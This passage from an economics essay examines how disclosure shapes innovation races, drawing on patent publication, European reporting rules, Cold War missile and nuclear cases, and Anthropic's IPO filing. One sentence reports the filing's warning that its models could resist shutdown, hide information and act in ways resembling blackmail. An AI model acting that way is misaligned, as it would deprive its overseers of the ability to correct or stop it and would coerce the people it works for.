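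The estimate for R&D comes from a different comparison, between firms in fields where patents had issued slowly and firms in fields where they had issued quickly. An additional 16 months or so of earlier publication was associated with a 4 percent increase in a firm's R&D. Hegde and colleagues say only that publication "possibly" increases R&D. In 2022 they estimated that secrecy fell by an average of about two years, which they revised to about a year and a half in the version published in 2023.

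A patent application must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so competitors received technical know-how that made their own research cheaper. An application also suggests that somebody thought the invention worth protecting, but it contains no sales figures. The 4 percent therefore should not be treated as a response to news about prize value.

Publication also changed what firms worked on. Very similar inventions became less alike, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that inventors stopped duplicating work once they could see that others had done it. This resembles the redirection in Kim and Poggi's model, where a firm gives up a search that its rival has already completed. Total R&D can therefore rise while fewer firms pursue the same prize. Some firms may also have licensed an invention instead of competing with it. *Patent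 Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical firms licensed inventions about ten months sooner after the law changed.

The law let applicants keep an application secret until the grant if they gave up foreign patents on the invention. For half of the applications from 2005, this would have added at least 20 months of secrecy. Inventors with valuable foreign markets had the most to lose by choosing secrecy, so publication may have been a weak signal of value as well as a source of know-how.

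The twin comparison works only because American inventors had overlooked many documents that were already public in Europe. The effect was larger for inventions with a twin at the Japanese office, which publishes in Japanese. Competitors can evidently miss information that anybody could check, though the few leading AI developers presumably watch each other more closely than thousands of inventors do.

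### Compulsory accounts

Financial accounts come closer to revealing the value of a prize. European Union rules require limited-liability firms to publish an income statement and a management report on risks, R&D and strategy, but countries can exempt smaller private firms from most of this. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) uses the fact that each country sets its own size limits for the exemption.

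Breuer and colleagues build one typical European size distribution for each industry and calculate what share of those firms each country's size limits would require to report. By this measure, the same industry faces a stricter reporting rule in one country than in another for reasons unrelated to its success there. A simple comparison of reporting and exempt firms would mislead, because firms that innovate successfully may grow past the limit. The study combines the measure with a confidential innovation survey, in which firms had little reason to adjust their answers with competitors in mind.

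If a rule makes another 10 percent of an industry's firms report, the share of firms that innovate falls by 5 percent, for example from 40 percent to 38 percent. The average firm spends less on innovation, but the industry's total spending doesn't fall, because a few firms, mostly larger ones, spend more. The firms that have to report innovate less, while their competitors, suppliers and customers innovate more.

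Germany provides a second comparison. It had such rules but didn't enforce them until 2007, and the reform affected only limited-liability firms. Innovation fell more in local markets with many of these firms than in markets with few. Total local spending also fell, mainly in markets with only one or two firms, where hardly anyone else could learn from the new accounts.

An income statement shows competitors how much a firm makes from its customers. Where more firms had to report, profit margins were lower and new products brought in less revenue, which is consistent with larger companies using the accounts to find profitable niches. Much of this hidden value is common to competitors, since a newcomer could sell to the same customers. But the management report also reveals plans and research, so competitors learn about more than profit.

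In the lottery contest, disclosing a common value raises expected total effort, but Breuer and colleagues find that total spending stays roughly level and shifts to fewer firms. One likely reason for the difference is that the contest takes the prize as given. A small firm deciding whether to develop a product knows that success will later appear in its accounts and attract larger competitors, so the duty to report reduces its expected gain before it has anything to disclose.

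A similar duty could discourage a small AI developer with a lucrative speciality and encourage much larger rivals to enter its market. The study is weaker evidence about the large rivals, because the largest European firms had to report under every country's rules, and Breuer and colleagues warn that this alone may explain the shift towards large firms. They also find that reporting made it easier for firms to raise money, though not by enough to make up for what competitors learned. The balance might be different for an AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars for chips.

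### Missiles, satellites and bombs

The historical cases in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* involve states with much more at stake. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager sort four of them by the size of the gap between the rivals and by whether the rivals could see it. Their model predicts more danger when a large gap is hidden or a small one is public, and they classify each case in line with that prediction. They chose the cases to illustrate the model, though, so the agreement doesn't test it.

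In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States tested its first in 1958. By 1961, the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four.

The Soviet boast was about capability, and nobody could check it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States might have held back if the Soviet leaders had supported their claims with evidence. But honest evidence would have shown how few missiles they had. The United States also did not give up when its Air Force believed it was far behind, although the model predicts that the trailing side would give up if both sides could see a wide gap. After officials knew that the United States was ahead,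 its arsenal grew from 40 missiles to more than 1,000 by 1965. Hostility, or the momentum of an existing programme, explains that growth at least as well as fear of a Soviet lead.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The launch would have been very hard to fake, so it was close to verifiable disclosure of capability. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority, but he now hurried the American programme, which had a failed launch in December and reached orbit in January. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this as a race between rivals who had discovered that they were close. But Sputnik also showed how much prestige a country could gain by being first, which was information about the value of the prize. Either discovery could explain the hurry. Haste could also have caused the failed launch, but the project had already run into repeated delays.

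Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik reached the American government in the same month, and a working satellite probably made the claim about missiles more believable, so the two are hardly independent pieces of evidence. Emery-Xu and colleagues nevertheless treat the American missile programme as a response to a large hidden gap and the satellite programme as a response to a small public one.

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret. It assembled its first weapon in 1979, had built five more by 1990, and dismantled the programme in 1990 and 1991. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy prevented a race because rivals didn't know how far behind they were. But they don't identify a rival that would otherwise have raced, and the two superpowers they mention already had far larger arsenals. Secrecy probably did more to protect South Africa from retaliation than to prevent a race.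 That protection was incomplete, because the United States took South Africa's refusal to allow inspections as a warning sign and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it. American officials drew a partly correct conclusion from silence, much as players do in disclosure experiments.

Their fourth case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states without nuclear weapons have agreed not to build them. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this restraint to public knowledge of the nuclear powers' arsenals, from which other states can tell that they could not catch up. But they also mention that treaty members receive help with civilian nuclear technology and that a state that raced would risk retaliation. These rewards and penalties could produce the same restraint even if the size of every arsenal were secret.

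Accepting the treaty's inspections also suggests that a state's prize is probably small, because a state that doesn't much want nuclear weapons loses little by giving them up. Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the race although both had the technical ability to build a bomb. North Korea had less capability but was much more hostile towards its rivals, and it began a programme. These choices seem to reflect differences in the value of the prize more than differences in what each state knew about its rivals' arsenals.

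The amount of uranium needed for an atomic bomb mattered to every country trying to build one. In 1939 and 1940, estimates ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on both sides still published important results. By 1942 the estimates were narrow enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and by 1944 spending on the Manhattan Project had grown to 0.4 percent of the country's GDP. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this growth as the effect of greater decisiveness. But the same calculations also showed that a bomb was worth pursuing for any country with the means to build one. The spending could therefore also reflect a higher estimate of the prize's value to all contestants, or the war itself.

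The American physicists worried about safety. Edward Teller feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He and his colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but they remained uneasy until after the first test. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Germany could hardly have proved its lack of progress to an enemy in wartime, even if it had wanted to.

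### Anthropic opens its books

AI developers have recently begun to disclose what they earn. On October 26, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before it sells shares to the American public. The table combines the filing's figures, as given in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, with the third-quarter results in BOL News' *Anthropic IPO*.

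| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion |

Anthropic compiled these figures itself. American rules require an independent auditor to examine the annual accounts in such a filing, but not the half-year or quarterly ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share sales, doesn't vouch for any of the figures, and the filing has a notice on its cover that no regulator has judged its accuracy. Past revenue is still fairly easy to verify, because customers' payments leave records.

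A careless reader can misinterpret even verified figures. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. According to Financial Express, $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge that arose because Anthropic had become more valuable, which raised the value of the notes that investors could convert into its shares. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* attributed the loss largely to the cost of computing power, but that cost was $8.9 billion. A rival that took the loss as evidence of a failing business would have concluded almost the opposite of what was true.

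Some commentators also drew conclusions from what the October filing left out. It had no full results for the third quarter, which had ended 26 days earlier, and they accused Anthropic of hiding them. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had not had time to prepare full statements, and that readers could work out the main results anyway. The results later showed that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss after a profitable second quarter. The commentators' suspicions about the results were therefore partly right, even if Anthropic had an innocent reason for the delay.

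Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* points out that Anthropic also left a blank for its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to BOL News, the company later gave a figure of $81 billion for October 31, up $10 billion in a month. Anthropic calculated this figure itself, assuming that customers will keep buying at the latest rate.

Investors had already reacted to a partial disclosure. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some of them valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion before it shared financial details at an investor event, and at about $1.5 trillion a week later. They may have been too optimistic while the company was silent, like the receivers in Sheth's experiment. But AI shares were falling worldwide at the time, so the new information may not have caused the whole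 drop.

A developer may have to show investors evidence of a large common prize to raise money, even if it would rather hide that evidence from its rivals. Anthropic (2026) set a price of $83 a share on November 18 and sold about 956 million shares of its own, which would raise $79.4 billion before fees. A separate private sale added $26 billion. Breuer and colleagues found that easier financing didn't make up for the harm of disclosure among Europe's smaller firms, but Anthropic evidently expected the money to help it more than informing its competitors would hurt it.

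A stock-market listing also commits a company to later disclosures. A listed American company has to report every quarter, whether the news is good or bad, so Anthropic has in effect chosen a disclosure policy before it knows what its next systems will earn.

### From revenue to the value of winning

The accounts show what Anthropic earns from its current position, but not what it would gain by winning the next stage. Growth from $386 million to $4.6 billion in a year suggests that customers will pay large sums for better systems, and some of that demand would be available to any developer. Kahawatungu also reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This could mean that customers become attached to one supplier, in which case part of the value is private to Anthropic, or equally that every supplier's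 customers were buying much more.

The share price reflects expectations about the future, but a rival couldn't infer the prize from it alone. Suppose investors gave Anthropic an even chance of winning. They would value the company at $1.5 trillion now if it would be worth $2.5 trillion after a victory and $0.5 trillion after a defeat. They would also value it at $1.5 trillion if it would be worth $1.6 trillion after a victory and $1.4 trillion after a defeat. The prize would be $2 trillion in the first case and only $0.2 trillion in the second.

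Anthropic's managers have made a more direct claim. In Mowshowitz's reading of the company's filing, their central business plan is to have AI improve itself ("closing the loop"), and they expect to lose to rivals if they don't achieve this. That implies a very large prize, but nobody can check the claim in advance. The filing is also written for investors, and a company selling shares has a commercial reason to describe its opportunity as enormous and a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong.

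The next table sorts Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures by what a rival could learn from them. The third row refers to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index and OpenAI's "Research acceleration", both from September 2026.

| Disclosure | What a rival could learn | Who produced it | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and costs | What the developer's current position earns | Anthropic | An audit of the accounts |
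| Future purchases of computing power | Planned effort | Anthropic | The contracts with suppliers |
| How far AI has automated or sped up the developer's research | Progress and capability | Each developer, about itself | An evaluator with access to internal work |
| Dangerous behaviour in tests | Risk | Anthropic | Outsiders who repeat the tests |
| The need to close the loop | The gap between winning and losing | Anthropic's managers | Nothing until the race is over |

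Evidence that AI speeds up research is also indirect evidence about the value of the prize. If a leading system helps its owner build the next one faster, a small lead can grow, and a developer loses more by coming second. But a rival would also learn from the same evidence how advanced the developer already is.

The Straits Times article *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that its models could resist being shut down, hide information and behave in ways that resemble blackmail. Such evidence of danger could make a rival more careful with its own systems, but it doesn't show how much either company would gain by winning.

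### Commitments and rivals' reactions

Anthropic also revealed that it had agreed to buy roughly $900 billion of computing power. Business Today reports that more than $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. Anthropic's revenue run rate at the end of October was $81 billion a year. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists commitments of at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI by 2029.

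These contracts are partly a report of future effort and partly a commitment to it. The commitment is weaker than the irreversible early spending in the signalling example, because much of the capacity will serve customers instead of research, and Anthropic warned investors that tighter credit could delay its suppliers' data centres.

Some competitors already knew part of this. Google develops its own AI systems, but it was also an early investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Google therefore knew what Anthropic had ordered from it without needing a public filing. A model with one informed developer and one uninformed rival leaves out such connections.

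On the day Anthropic published its filing, Khaleej Times reported that Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX had agreed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Neither rival can have been responding to the full accounts. The earlier investor event might have influenced them, though deals of that size usually take longer than a week to arrange.

OpenAI filed for an IPO confidentially, so the public could not read its filing (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). By November it was considering a listing in 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had delayed the sale to address safety concerns. That may be true, but unsettled markets had also led other companies to postpone their listings. Disclosure was one-sided, because OpenAI could now study Anthropic's accounts while keeping its own private.

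It is similarly hard to tell whether a developer released a new system in reaction to a rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities, yet the company later released Claude Opus 5.5. The Straits Times describes this as an effort to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers prepare such systems long before release, so Anthropic might well have launched Opus 5.5 even if OpenAI had released nothing.

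### What auditors and evaluators can certify

Most proposals for outside checks on AI developers concern safety. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers publish more about their training data, safety practices, pre-release tests and effects on society. They argue that independent evaluators should be able to verify safety claims, and that the law should protect those evaluators and whistleblowers. They don't include a developer's expected profits among the gaps that new rules should fill.

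Legislators in Illinois and New York have considered bills that would require leading developers to publish safety plans and undergo annual outside audits. An audit could confirm that a company follows its plan. Rivals could read the plan, and perhaps a summary of the audit, without learning how much the company hoped to earn or how capable its next system was. They might still draw conclusions from a plan that suddenly became stricter or looser.

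The White House accord also concentrates on safety. Gan observes that its four layers of controls and audits do not limit how fast the companies develop new systems. In Gan's model, the audits can reduce risk by improving safety work, but they leave each company with the same reason to race. Gan also distinguishes monitoring how much computing power goes to safety from publishing research findings, because monitoring gives rivals nothing they could use to catch up.

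Rivals still find it hard to judge each other's safety practices. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* reports that, on the day Anthropic set its share price, Altman questioned whether either OpenAI or Anthropic fully understood the other's precautions. He also warned that the race could encourage companies to take excessive risks. By then, OpenAI could read Anthropic's revenue to the nearest million dollars. If rivals can see evidence of a large prize much more clearly than evidence of care, they may race harder without becoming any more confident that the others are being careful.

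Anthropic went further in September 2026 by pledging to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as confirming that it will do this whatever its competitors do. Anthropic would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. An evaluator with enough access could check the safety work, test unreleased systems and see how quickly research was advancing. This would support mutual restraint only if rivals learned quickly about any acceleration, so a private report to Anthropic's managers would not be enough.

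Embedded evaluators could also reduce uncertainty about the value of the prize, if a company allowed it. They could see whether the company's disclosed revenue forecast was the one its managers used to plan hiring and order chips. That would be good evidence of what the managers believe, which matters more to a rival trying to predict the company's effort than whether those beliefs are correct.
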